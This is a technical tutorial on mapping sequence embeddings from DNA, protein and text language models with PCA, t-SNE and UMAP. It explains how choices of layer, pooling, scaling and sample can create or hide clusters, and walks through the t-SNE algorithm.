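# Clustering Sequence Embeddings with t-SNE and UMAP to Interpret What a Model Has Learned

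## What sequence embeddings are and what a map of them is meant to show

A sequence embedding is the list of numbers that a neural network computes for a sequence, such as a stretch of DNA, a protein or a sentence. The list often contains several hundred numbers or more, too many for a person to learn much by looking at them. To find out what a network has learned, researchers often take the embeddings of thousands of sequences, reduce each one to two numbers with an algorithm such as t-SNE or UMAP, and plot the results. The points usually form clumps. If the clumps match a known distinction, for instance if genes fall in one and the DNA between genes in another, researchers may conclude that the network has learned that distinction.

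That conclusion may be right, but inferring what a network has learned from clusters on a plot takes several steps, and any of them can fail while the plot still looks convincing.

### From a sequence to a vector

Most of these networks are language models, which learn by predicting missing pieces of sequences. The model's software first cuts each sequence into units called tokens. In English, a token is a word or part of a word. DNA has no words, and modellers have tried several ways of cutting it. *The DNA dialect* (Veiner and Supek, 2026), a guide to DNA models, compares them. Some models use single bases as tokens, and some use fixed blocks of up to six bases. Others use byte pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging tokens that often occur side by side.

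A model with single-base tokens receives the 24-base window ATGGCCTATAAAGGCTCACCTGAG as 24 tokens. A model with six-base tokens receives it as four (ATGGCC, TATAAA, GGCTCA and CCTGAG), each from a vocabulary of 4⁶ = 4,096 possible blocks. The sentence "The bank raised its rates" gives five tokens if every word is one token.

Each token in the vocabulary has a starting vector, a row of numbers that training adjusts. In BERT, a Google language model whose design many DNA models copy, the row has 768 numbers, so a model of that size turns the four-token window into a table of four rows and 768 columns. Twelve layers then rewrite the table in turn. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from the other rows into each row, and further arithmetic transforms the result. The numbers in the table after a given layer are that layer's activations. The word "bank" starts with the same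 vector in "The bank raised its rates" and "The river burst its bank", but by the last layer the two vectors differ because attention has mixed in information from "rates" in one and "river" in the other. Similarly, TATAAA can have different final vectors just before a gene and in the middle of a repeat.

Finally, the model converts vectors into predictions. *Genomic Language Models* (Benegas, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes this process for DNA. The training program hides a base, as in TAG?CC, the model computes a vector for the hidden position from the bases around it, and a last step turns that vector into probabilities for A, C, G and T. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that the true base becomes more probable. Training for masked models like this usually hides 10 to 20 per cent of the tokens at a time. Other models only predict the next token. Neither kind is given labels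 such as "gene" or "promoter", so it is interesting when embeddings seem to correspond to them.

The final table still has one row per token. To get a single vector for the whole window, a researcher has to pool the rows, for example by averaging all four into one row of 768 numbers. That row is the window's embedding, a point in 768-dimensional space.

Similar sequences tend to land near each other in that space partly because of how the model is trained. The last step applies the same weights to every vector, so two positions that call for the same prediction need vectors that this step treats alike. "The bank raised its" and "The lender raised its" call for much the same next word, and training tends to move their vectors together. This is only a tendency, because the training objective rewards good predictions and does not include distance. Contrastive training, by contrast, rewards closeness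 directly. Veiner and Supek describe a DNA model, DNABERT-S, whose training pulls together the vectors of two fragments from the same species and pushes apart those of fragments from different species. A map of DNABERT-S embeddings that groups fragments by species is therefore more a check that the training worked than a discovery.

The rest of the answer applies even to an untrained network. Two windows that differ in one base share three of their four six-base tokens, so a network with random weights does nearly the same arithmetic on both and usually gives them similar vectors.

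### Distance, projection and grouping

"Near" needs a definition. The usual one is Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to more coordinates:

d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₇₆₈ − y₇₆₈)²)

The main alternative is cosine distance, 1 − (x · y)/(‖x‖‖y‖), which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. Both distances are easy to compute in any number of dimensions but hard to draw in more than three.

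Dimensionality reduction replaces each long vector with a short one while trying to preserve some chosen property of the data. If each short vector has two numbers, the result can be plotted on a page. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, the paper that introduced t-SNE, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) call such a picture a map. The word is apt because a flat map of the round earth also has to distort something. In their example, 11 points in ten dimensions can all be the same distance from one another, but on a plane only three can. Any flat picture of those 11 points will therefore falsely show some pairs as closer than others.

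Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest method. It subtracts the average vector m from every embedding, then finds the direction v₁ along which the points vary most. Among the directions at right angles to v₁, it then finds the direction v₂ along which they vary most. A point x gets the map coordinates (x − m) · v₁ and (x − m) · v₂. No other linear projection to two dimensions keeps more of the variance. The earliest such plot that de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) found for their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* dates from 1960 and shows shell measurements of 48 turtles.

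Because PCA is linear, its axes can be interpreted. Each is a fixed weighted sum of the original numbers, and a reader can look up the weights. But PCA preserves the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and the property of interest may not lie along them. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026) gives an example from DNABERT-2, a DNA model. Simple classifiers using its 768-number embeddings did well at recognising one type of promoter, the stretch of DNA at which the cell starts to read a gene. Yet the classes separated only to a limited degree on a two-dimensional PCA plot of the same embeddings, because the projection had lost most of the information that distinguished them.

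PCA also mainly keeps dissimilar points far apart. t-SNE and UMAP mainly keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it, and they distort the space to do so. This is why their maps show clumps much more clearly than PCA plots do, and why McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), who introduced UMAP, warn that the axes of a UMAP map have no specific meaning.

These methods only give each point a position. Grouping the points is a separate step, in which a clustering algorithm gives each one a label, such as "cluster 3", rather than a position. An analyst can cluster the original vectors without drawing a map, or draw a map without clustering, in which case viewers group the points by eye. Critics mostly focus on the maps, but de Bodt and colleagues point out that clustering can distort data even more, because it forces all data into separate groups, including data that vary continuously.

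The positions of points on a published map come from the embeddings, and the colours come from somebody's labels. In their experiments, van der Maaten and Hinton used the known class of each point only to choose its colour after the point had been placed. So when a map shows a red clump and a blue clump, the finding is that the positions agree with the labels. If the layout algorithm had seen the labels, this agreement would be weak evidence about the embeddings.

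### How the practice spread

Most of the data sets in the 2008 paper were images. Its best-known map shows 6,000 handwritten digits, which t-SNE separated almost perfectly into the ten digit classes. Each image was a vector of 784 raw pixel values rather than a learned representation.

Mapping what a network has learned was among the first uses of t-SNE. *Supplemental Material for Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) includes a map of vectors for the 1,000 most common words in a body of news text. A small language model had learned the vectors, 100 numbers per word, by predicting each word from the five before it. The names of the months appeared close together on the map, as did the forms of the verb "be". In an email from July of that year, Hinton told a colleague that plotting such vectors in two dimensions gave "cute pictures", and that his group had looked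 at the individual numbers and could not understand them. The method still appeals for much the same reason, since the neighbourhoods in an embedding are often readable even though its individual coordinates are hard to interpret.

UMAP came ten years after t-SNE and produced comparable maps in less time. McInnes and colleagues used it to map three million word vectors in about 200 minutes, while t-SNE took several days. They also tested it on gene activity in about 20,000 mouse cells. Single-cell biology became the field that adopted these maps most widely, and De Bodt and colleagues describe them as nearly ubiquitous there.

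The practice spread from biology and language to large sequence models. Benegas and colleagues show a map of embeddings from GPN, a plant DNA model, in which coding sequence is separate from untranslated regions. *GENERator* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used UMAP to map DNA segments from six broad groups of organisms and found six well-separated clusters, which became more distinct with a larger model and longer segments. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applied UMAP to representations of emotions in three language models, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, and found that positive, neutral and negative emotions formed fairly coherent groups.

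Researchers disagree about whether such pictures count as evidence. Some critics have compared them to reading tea leaves and want scientists to stop using them. De Bodt and colleagues defend them as tools for exploration, closer to a microscope than to a statistical test. They report that maps helped them find things they were not looking for, such as a cluster of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, and that maps reveal duplicated samples and wrong labels. In their view, a map suggests hypotheses that have to be tested by other means. That seems the right way to treat the GENERator map as well, but the hypothesis still has to be specified, because "the model has learned taxonomy" conflates at least three claims.

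### Three questions about a cluster

A map can show separate groups where the original vectors have no clear separation. McInnes and colleagues, who developed UMAP, caution that it can find structure in noise. A map can also miss groups that exist, so the lack of clumps in the DNABERT-2 plot does not show that the groups are absent. Only measurements in the original space can settle whether the groups are present.

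Wu and colleagues argue that their clusters reflect deep signatures of evolutionary relatedness, because they sampled the segments from random positions in the genomes, so the segments had no reason to resemble one another locally. This rules out local similarity as an explanation, but the clusters could also reflect overall differences in how often genomes use each base and each short combination of bases. A random segment carries that signature wherever it comes from, and a plain count of short subsequences (a k-mer baseline) would detect it without a neural network. Crediting the clusters to training requires showing that they are missing or weaker both in such counts and in the embeddings of an untrained copy of the model.

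Clusters can show that the embeddings contain information about a feature, but not that the model uses that information. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, often, on one common account, as a direction in the original embedding space. Probes, which are usually simple classifiers trained to predict a known label from the embeddings, have the same limitation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports a related worry that a complex probe may itself learn a distinction that the network never uses. To show that a model uses some information, a researcher has to change that information inside the model and see whether the model's predictions change.

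An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A laboratory has 1,000 promoters, each 300 bases long, and 1,000 pieces of coding sequence, each 600 bases long. The model uses one token per base and its software requires inputs of equal length, so the software adds 300 blank padding tokens to each promoter. A researcher then averages the vectors over all 600 positions and forgets to exclude the padding. For simplicity, suppose each vector has two numbers instead of 768. Suppose also that the vectors for real bases average about (4, 2) in every sequence, promoter or coding, give or take 0.3, and that each padding position has the vector (0, 6). The coding sequences then get embeddings near (4, 2), while the promoters, which are half padding, get embeddings near (2, 4).

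The two groups are about 2.8 apart in the original vectors, with a scatter of 0.3 or less inside each, so a map that shows one island of promoters and another of coding sequence is accurate. But training did not create this separation, because an untrained network would also assign the padding a vector, though a different one, and averaging would pull the promoters halfway towards it. The model does not use the separation either. Models of this kind normally block attention to padding, so deleting it would leave every prediction for a real base unchanged. The average that separates the groups is computed only in the researcher's own script, after the model has finished. A probe trained on these embeddings would tell promoters from coding sequence almost without error, but that would not show that the model had learned the difference.

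Sequence length can produce clusters in real data too. *Exploring the limits of pre-trained embeddings in machine-guided protein design* (2026) compares ways of representing variants of a protein from AAV, a virus that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. One of them, one-hot encoding, uses no network and writes each amino acid as a row of zeros with a single one. A t-SNE map of the one-hot vectors showed well-defined clusters, each containing sequences of nearly all the same length. Embeddings from protein language models showed no clear grouping by length. Neither representation grouped the variants by whether they yield a viable virus, the property the study aimed to predict.

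## Extracting and preparing the vectors

t-SNE and UMAP both start by finding each embedding's nearest neighbours in the original space. This gives a neighbour graph, a network that links each point to, say, its 15 nearest points. The layout step then tries to keep linked points together on the page. Every decision made before that step can change the links, so two researchers who run the same model on the same sequences can get different clusters without either of them making a mistake.

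### The unit and the layer

A point can represent a token, a fixed-length window or a whole sequence such as a gene. A token's neighbours are mostly copies of the same token in similar surroundings, which suits questions about short motifs. A window's vector mixes everything inside the window. Chao, Magzoub and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting dynamic expression patterns in budding yeast*, trained a language model on 165 fungal genomes cut into windows of 16,384 bases. In baker's yeast, a window of that size holds a median of nine genes. Neighbours in a graph of such windows would be windows with a similar mix of genes, and no cluster could correspond to promoters. Whole genes avoid the mixing, but they differ in length, which can affect which points are neighbours.

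Each layer changes every vector, so neighbours after one layer may be far apart after another. Most researchers use vectors from the last layer, though it is often not the most informative. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared all the layers of three language models on text-embedding tasks. In nearly every task an intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2 to 16 per cent on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

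The best layer to use also varies among biological models. *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) examined two models of gene activity in single cells. For ordering cells along a process of change, the best layer was 60 per cent of the way through the network and did up to 31 per cent better than the last layer. For predicting how T cells respond to a perturbation, the best depth ranged from 0 to 96 per cent, depending on how activated the cells were. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct DNA from averaged vectors. The decoders worked best on vectors from layers 15 to 22 of the model NTv2 and from block 26 of Evo 2.

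*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using the deepest layer at which the activations keep a moderate scale, the vectors still point in varied directions and the results repeat across random seeds. In Evo-1-8k, a DNA model with 32 blocks, these properties broke down sharply at layer 11, so the experiments used layer 10. Fixing the rule in advance also stops a researcher from drawing maps from several layers and publishing only the one with the clearest clusters.

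Chao and colleagues mapped ten layers of the model on which they built Shorkie, a gene-expression predictor. The layers ran from the last pooling step before the first attention layer to the last dense layer before the output. They cut the yeast genome into promoters (the 500 bases before each start codon), gene bodies and intergenic regions, and padded every piece to 16,384 bases. For each layer, they averaged the output over all positions and ran t-SNE. They report that the first attention layer and later layers separated the three kinds of region. Six of the maps appear in *Supplemental Figures of Predicting dynamic expression patterns in budding yeast*, but for two of them the early layers named in the caption differ from those in the panel labels. There is no measurement of the difference between layers in the paper or its supplement, so it is unclear whether the separation grows with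 depth.

The padding may explain part of it. A promoter fills 3 per cent of the padded input, a gene of 1,500 bases fills 9 per cent and a transposable element of 6,000 bases fills 37 per cent. The methods section does not describe a step that excludes padding from the average. If the padding was included, each class had its own typical share of it at every layer, as in the previous section's invented example. The classes also share DNA, since most promoters lie in what the study counts as intergenic regions. The model has clearly learned something about promoters, because its predictions recover known binding motifs, but the maps are weak evidence of this. Using windows of equal length, or running the same pieces through an untrained copy of the model, would be a fairer test.

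### Pooling

With mean pooling, sequences become neighbours when their overall content is similar. Maximum pooling keeps the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens. It can make neighbours of sequences that share one strong local signal, but sequence length also affects the result because longer sequences have more chances of a high value.

First-token pooling represents a sequence by its first token's vector, usually that of the special classification token that BERT-like models add at the start. This can work when attention runs in both directions, but in a model that predicts the next token, the first token receives no information from later tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that, past a certain layer in such models, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every input, so a neighbour graph of those vectors would be close to meaningless.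 The last token has received information from the whole sequence, but training shapes its vector to predict what comes next, so its neighbours may mostly be sequences with similar endings.

The largest comparison of pooling methods for DNA is in *Benchmarking DNA foundation models for genomic and genetic tasks* by Feng, Wu and colleagues (2025). They trained random forests, a standard kind of classifier, on pooled embeddings from five models. Mean pooling was significantly better than both the summary token and the maximum on 35 to 42 of 52 two-class datasets, depending on the model. They scored the classifiers by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Switching from the summary token to the mean raised the AUC by an average of 1.4 per cent for the model GROVER and 8.7 per cent for HyenaDNA. On promoters from one bacterium, HyenaDNA's AUC rose from 0.689 to 0.864. The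 switch also reduced the differences between models. Their average AUCs ranged from 0.708 to 0.799 with the summary token and from 0.795 to 0.822 with the mean. Some published rankings of models may therefore partly reflect the pooling methods used.

Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, took their 57 datasets from the same benchmark and got a less uniform result. Their main subject is the comparison with k-mer counts, but they also report the mean Matthews correlation (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect) under several pooling rules:

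| Model | Mean | Maximum | Classification token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | 0.602 | 0.565 | – | – |
| Caduceus | 0.518 | 0.465 | – | 0.403 |
| HyenaDNA | 0.497 | 0.411 | – | 0.331 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.428 | 0.381 | 0.463 | – |
| Evo2-1B | 0.245 | 0.295 | – | – |

DNABERT-2 did better with its classification token and Evo2-1B with the maximum. The classification-token figure covers only 54 of the datasets, but on those 54 the token still scored 0.035 higher than the mean. Feng and colleagues, who also used random forests, instead found the mean significantly better for DNABERT-2 on 41 of 52 datasets. The two studies used different scores, which may explain the disagreement. For DNABERT-2 it seems sensible to build the graph twice, once with the classification token and once with the mean. Evo2-1B's low scores may be partly due to the choice of layer, since Civale and colleagues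 used only final layers.

Results for text also favour the mean. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, tested RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the Matthews correlation was 0.475 with the mean and 0.265 with the first token. They also compared sentence pairs by cosine similarity, without a classifier, and the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.650 for the mean and 0.532 for the first token.

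That last test is closer to what a neighbour graph does than the DNA benchmarks are. A random forest splits the data on one coordinate at a time, so it can ignore useless coordinates and is unaffected by their scale, whereas a distance adds up all the coordinates. Good classification therefore shows that the vectors contain the information, but the nearest neighbours may still depend on something else. Averaging can also dilute a local signal, because a splice site a few bases long makes up about 1 per cent of a 600-base window. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* found that local biological signals were partly present in DNA models but not always accessible in the final pooled embeddings.

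DNA has two strands, so a database may record the same piece as ATGGCC or, read from the other strand, as GGCCAT. Many models give the two readings different vectors. Averaging these vectors removes any clusters that only reflect which strand the database recorded, but it also blurs differences that depend on direction. Civale and colleagues tested the equivalent step on counts of six-base subsequences. Merging the strands improved results on 20 of 26 tasks in which the strand should not matter, and the median effect was zero on 29 tasks in which it does. Chao and colleagues instead flipped the pieces from the minus strand so that all genes read in the same direction.

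### When a few coordinates decide the distances

In many language models, a few coordinates take values thousands of times larger than the rest. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found values of around 3,000 in three fixed coordinates in each of GPT-2 (coordinates 138, 378 and 447), Pythia and Llama. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) measured a value of 17,536 in one coordinate of the first token's vector after layer 8 of a Qwen model with about a billion parameters. A version of the model with a modified attention step had a peak value of 378.

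Whether these spikes are present depends on the layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through several models. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers of two blocks each, a block in layer 7 adds the spike and blocks in the last two layers cancel it. Spikes can therefore distort distances in the middle layers, which are often the most informative.

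Suppose three embeddings have three coordinates each, and the first coordinate is a spike:

A = (3000, 1, 2), B = (3040, 1, 2), C = (3020, 4, 5)

A and B agree on everything except the spike. Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean m from its values and divides by its standard deviation s, so that x becomes (x − m)/s. Here s is 16.3 for the first coordinate and 1.41 for the other two. The vectors become A = (−1.22, −0.71, −0.71), B = (1.22, −0.71, −0.71) and C = (0, 1.41, 1.41), and the Euclidean distances change as follows:

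| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40.0 | 2.45 |
| A and C | 20.4 | 3.24 |
| B and C | 20.4 | 3.24 |

Before standardising, C is the nearest neighbour of both A and B. Afterwards A and B are each other's nearest neighbours.

Cosine distance has a different problem with the same vectors. The spike makes all three point in nearly the same direction, so every cosine similarity is above 0.99999 and the values differ only from the seventh decimal place on, about the limit of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. If the spike were exactly 3,000 in every vector, it would cancel out of the Euclidean distances, but the cosine similarities would still be close to 1. Subtracting the mean removes a constant offset like that, but a large coordinate that varies also needs rescaling.

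Mean pooling can make a coordinate depend on sequence length when one token always has a very large value there. If the first token always has 3,000 in a coordinate where the other tokens have values near 0, the average is about 100 for a sequence of 30 tokens and about 10 for one of 300. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this. Standardising reduces the coordinate's weight, but the coordinate still varies with length.

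A shared direction can also be spread over many coordinates, where no single large value gives it away. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two checks. The first is the average cosine similarity of randomly paired embeddings, over 10,000 pairs. The second compares the length of the average vector with the average length of the M vectors:

R = ‖(x₁ + … + x_M)/M‖ / ((‖x₁‖ + … + ‖x_M‖)/M)

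Values near 1 on either check mean that the vectors mostly point the same way.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured 19 text models. In GPT-2, one coordinate held 41 per cent of the variance, and pairs of random sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. Protein models can be similar. *A Look at the Isotropy of Pretrained Protein Language Models* (Hakim, Roy and Rahman, 2025) found that ProtBERT and ProtXLNet effectively used only 2 to 14 dimensions.

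Vectors with a high average cosine can still hold useful information. RoBERTa's averaged vectors had a mean cosine of 0.984 in Wagh and Singh's tests, yet agreed fairly well with human ratings. But in Mamba-130M, a model that reads text by updating a running state, the raw final states had a mean cosine of 0.9999, and a probe trained on them put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class.

### Standardising, PCA and the choice of distance

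Standardising gives every coordinate equal weight when finding neighbours. This helps if the large coordinates are spikes, but it also amplifies coordinates that barely vary and may hold only noise. PCA, by contrast, can drop the directions that vary least. Keeping all the principal components only rotates the data and leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. Keeping only the first 50, a common choice, removes noise and speeds up the neighbour search, but it can also lose the distinction of interest, as the two-dimensional PCA plot of DNABERT-2's promoters did.

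A third option is to remove the leading components and keep the rest. Parupudi scored each model by how well cosine similarity ranked sentence pairs. In the nine models with the most concentrated variance, removing the top ten directions raised the average rank correlation from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions changed it little. In the other ten models, removing the top ten lowered the score by 0.014, because their leading directions carried real signal. Whether to remove the leading components should therefore depend on measurements of the embeddings being analyzed.

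After this preparation, the choice between Euclidean and cosine distance often matters little. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so both give the same neighbours. They can give different neighbours only when the vectors differ in length. In Parupudi's tests, Euclidean distance scored 0.0002 lower than cosine in the well-spread models and 0.006 lower in the concentrated ones. Comparing the rank order of the coordinates helped more, scoring 0.053 higher than cosine in the concentrated models, because a huge coordinate then counts only as the top rank.

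### Which sequences go in

The graph also depends on the sample. If the sample contains 20 copies of one transposable element and each point has 15 links, every copy links only to other copies, and the group can become an island on the map. The group also exists in the original space, but it shows only that the sample contained copies.

Near-copies have a similar effect, because similar sequences tend to have similar embeddings. *Intrinsic Evaluation of DNA Embeddings in Genome Language Models* found this for yeast. Overlapping windows are a common source of near-copies. Chao and colleagues started a new training window every 4,096 bases, so each window shares 75 per cent of its bases with the nearest window on either side, 50 per cent with the second and 25 per cent with the third. On a map of those windows, six of a point's 15 links could go to windows that overlap it. To keep their test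 data independent, they removed training sequences that aligned with test sequences at 30 per cent identity or more over at least 5 per cent of their length. Applying a similar filter within the sample before mapping would reduce the number of near-copies.

Class sizes also matter. If a sample has only eight tRNA genes and each point has 15 links, every tRNA gene must have at least eight links to members of other classes, however distinct the tRNA genes are. PCA makes rare classes even harder to see. Two groups whose centres lie a distance D apart, with shares p and 1 − p of the sample, add p(1 − p)D² to the variance along the line between them. That is 0.25D² for equal groups but only 0.0099D² if one group makes up 1 per cent of the sample, so PCA may keep the direction in the first case and drop it in the second.

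Including very different groups of sequences can also create a pattern. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) ran PCA on 13 groups of sequences, including shuffled and random ones. The first axis correlated at 0.961 with how poorly the model predicted each sequence. Because differences between the groups could have inflated this figure, the paper repeats the analysis within groups. For random sequences alone, the first axis still explained 34.4 per cent of the variance but was almost uncorrelated with prediction quality.

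## Making a map with t-SNE

Once the vectors are ready, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) can lay them out on a plane. It revises SNE, which Hinton and Roweis published in 2002. The program first converts the distances between the original vectors into affinities, which measure how strongly each pair of points counts as neighbours. It then computes affinities between positions on the map and moves the map points step by step until the two sets of affinities match as well as possible. The original vectors influence the map only through their affinities, apart from any effect they have on the starting positions.

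### Affinities in the original space

For each point i, the program centres a Gaussian, or bell curve, on the vector xᵢ and gives every other point j a share of the affinity:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The shares add up to 1, and the width σᵢ controls how quickly they fall with distance.

Suppose a point has only three neighbours, at squared distances 1, 4 and 9, and its width is 1. The three exponentials are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011, which add up to 0.753. Dividing each by that total gives affinities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The third neighbour is three times as far away as the first but has about 1/55 of its affinity.

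Adding 100 to all three squared distances would leave these affinities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to show that weakly and strongly separated data can give the same map.

The user does not choose the widths directly, but sets one perplexity for the whole map, and the program finds the width that gives each point that perplexity:

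Perp(i) = 2^H(i), where H(i) = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the Shannon entropy of the shares, in bits. If k neighbours have equal shares, the perplexity is exactly k, so perplexity is an effective number of neighbours. In the example, H is 0.79 and the perplexity is about 1.7, since the first neighbour has most of the affinity. Doubling the width to 2 changes the affinities to 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18 and raises the perplexity to 2.8. Perplexity always rises with width, so a simple search can find the right width for any target. For a perplexity of 2, the width is about 1.16.

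Giving each point its own width lets the method handle data that are dense in some places and sparse in others. If another point's three neighbours are twice as far away, at squared distances 4, 16 and 36, a width of 2 gives it the same affinities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The affinities therefore do not reflect the difference in density, and near-identical copies of a transposable element can take up about as much room on the map as a loose collection of genes.

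The shares are not symmetric. An outlier may have a nearest neighbour that itself has many closer points. The program therefore averages the two directions and divides by the number of points n, so that the affinities of all ordered pairs add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

Van der Maaten and Hinton considered using one width for all pairs instead, but an outlier would then have tiny affinities to every other point, and its place on the map would hardly affect the result. With the average, each point's affinities add up to more than 1/2n, so even a sequence unlike any other in the sample is pulled towards its neighbours.

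Most pairs of distant points have affinities close to zero, and modern programs skip them. They keep only each point's nearest neighbours, three times as many as the perplexity, or 90 at the usual default of 30. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020) tested how much the exact values matter by comparing two maps of 70,000 handwritten digits, one made with Gaussian affinities and the other with equal affinities for each point's 15 nearest neighbours. The maps were almost identical. The neighbour graph seems to determine most of the layout, which is why choices about layers, pooling and scaling can change the clusters so much.

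### Affinities on the map

For two map points yᵢ and yⱼ, the affinity is

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This curve is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, the "t" in the method's name. It falls much more slowly with distance than a Gaussian does, and it has the same width everywhere on the map.

The program then looks for the positions that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities matches another:

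C = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

C is zero if the two sets match exactly, but some errors raise it more than others. If two close neighbours have p = 0.1 and the map puts them far apart, with q = 0.001, the pair adds 0.1 × ln 100 ≈ 0.46 to C. If p = 0.001 and q = 0.1, the pair adds about −0.005. This second error still raises C indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and a pair with too much leaves less for the others, but the effect is much smaller. Minimising C therefore tends to keep neighbours together, though it can also place some distant points side by side.

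### Attraction and repulsion

The gradient shows how the cost changes when one map point moves:

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

At each step the program moves every point a little way against its gradient. The learning rate sets the size of the move, and a momentum term adds part of the previous one. (The pseudocode in the 2008 paper has a plus sign before the gradient, which would increase the cost if a programmer copied it literally.)

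If pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ, the two points are too far apart for their affinity, and the step moves i towards j. If it is smaller, i moves away. Splitting the bracket gives two forces on i for each other point j:

- attraction towards j, of strength pᵢⱼ d / (1 + d²)
- repulsion from j, of strength qᵢⱼ d / (1 + d²)

Here d is the distance between the two points on the map. Only points linked in the neighbour graph attract each other, while all pairs repel. An island forms where a group of points has many links within it and few to the rest.

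Attraction also reaches farther than repulsion. It is strongest at d = 1 and still has a fifth of that strength at d = 10, so it can reunite two halves of a group that the starting positions separated. Repulsion between two points fades roughly with the cube of their distance, because qᵢⱼ also shrinks as they separate. If no links connect two islands, they drift apart more and more slowly, and nothing in the original data sets the width of the gap between them.

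The function that t-SNE minimizes has many local minima, and gradient descent may stop in any of them. Van der Maaten and Hinton acknowledge that different random starting positions can give different maps, though they found that the quality of the maps varied little between runs.

### The crowding problem

SNE, the older method, used a Gaussian on the map as well as in the original space, and its maps tended to crowd all the points into the middle. Van der Maaten and Hinton say this happens because a plane has too little room for points at moderate distances.

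Handwritten digits are estimated to vary in about ten dimensions. In ten dimensions, doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while doubling a disc's radius on a plane multiplies its area by only four. Suppose points fill a ten-dimensional region evenly and a given point has one neighbour within distance 1. It then has about 1,023 more between distances 1 and 2, and the map needs a disc of radius 32 to fit them all at the same density. If the map shows the shortest distances correctly, it has to put most of the moderately distant points much too far away. In SNE, each of those misplaced points exerts a small attraction, and thousands of these together pull the map inwards and close the gaps between groups.

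The Student t-distribution eases this by making large map distances acceptable. In the three-neighbour example, suppose the nearest neighbour lies at distance 1 on the map, and the other two lie where the ratios between their map affinities match the ratios between their original affinities. The two kinds of curve then ask for very different distances:

| | First neighbour | Second neighbour | Third neighbour |
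|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the original space | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Map distance with a Gaussian | 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Map distance with a Student t | 1 | 2.8 | 10.4 |

These figures show only a tendency, because a real map has to fit all pairs at once. If the first two neighbours belong to the point's own group and the third belongs to another, the table also shows how t-SNE pulls groups apart. The third neighbour is 1.5 times as far away as the second in the original space, but would be 3.7 times as far away on the map. The white space that makes t-SNE maps so readable comes partly from this curve.

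### Early exaggeration

Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the maps improved if they multiplied all the pᵢⱼ by 4 for the first 50 steps, which they called early exaggeration. The qᵢⱼ still add up to 1, so they cannot match the inflated values, and attraction dominates. Groups contract into tight clumps with empty space between them, so they can move past one another more easily. In 2014 van der Maaten raised the factor to 12 and the duration to 250 steps, which are still the usual defaults.

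Cai and Ma (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of t-SNE for Visualizing High-Dimensional Clustered Data*, worked out what this stage does mathematically. At the start all the points lie very close together, so 1 + d² is about 1 for every pair and every qᵢⱼ is about 1/(n(n − 1)). With exaggeration factor α and step size h, which absorbs the 4 in the gradient, each step becomes approximately

yᵢ ← yᵢ + h Σⱼ (α pᵢⱼ − 1/(n(n − 1))) (yⱼ − yᵢ)

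The numbers that multiply yⱼ − yᵢ no longer depend on the map, so each step applies the same linear operation, which mostly moves each point towards the average of its neighbours.

Suppose four points on a line form two pairs of neighbours, A with B and C with D. A starts at 0.01, B at −0.03, C at 0.02 and D at 0.04. If we ignore the weak repulsion and move each point 40 per cent of the way to its partner at each step, the first step takes A to −0.006 and B to −0.014. The gap between them shrinks from 0.04 to 0.008, then to 0.0016 after the second step. A and B converge on −0.01, the average of their starting positions, and C and D converge on 0.03.

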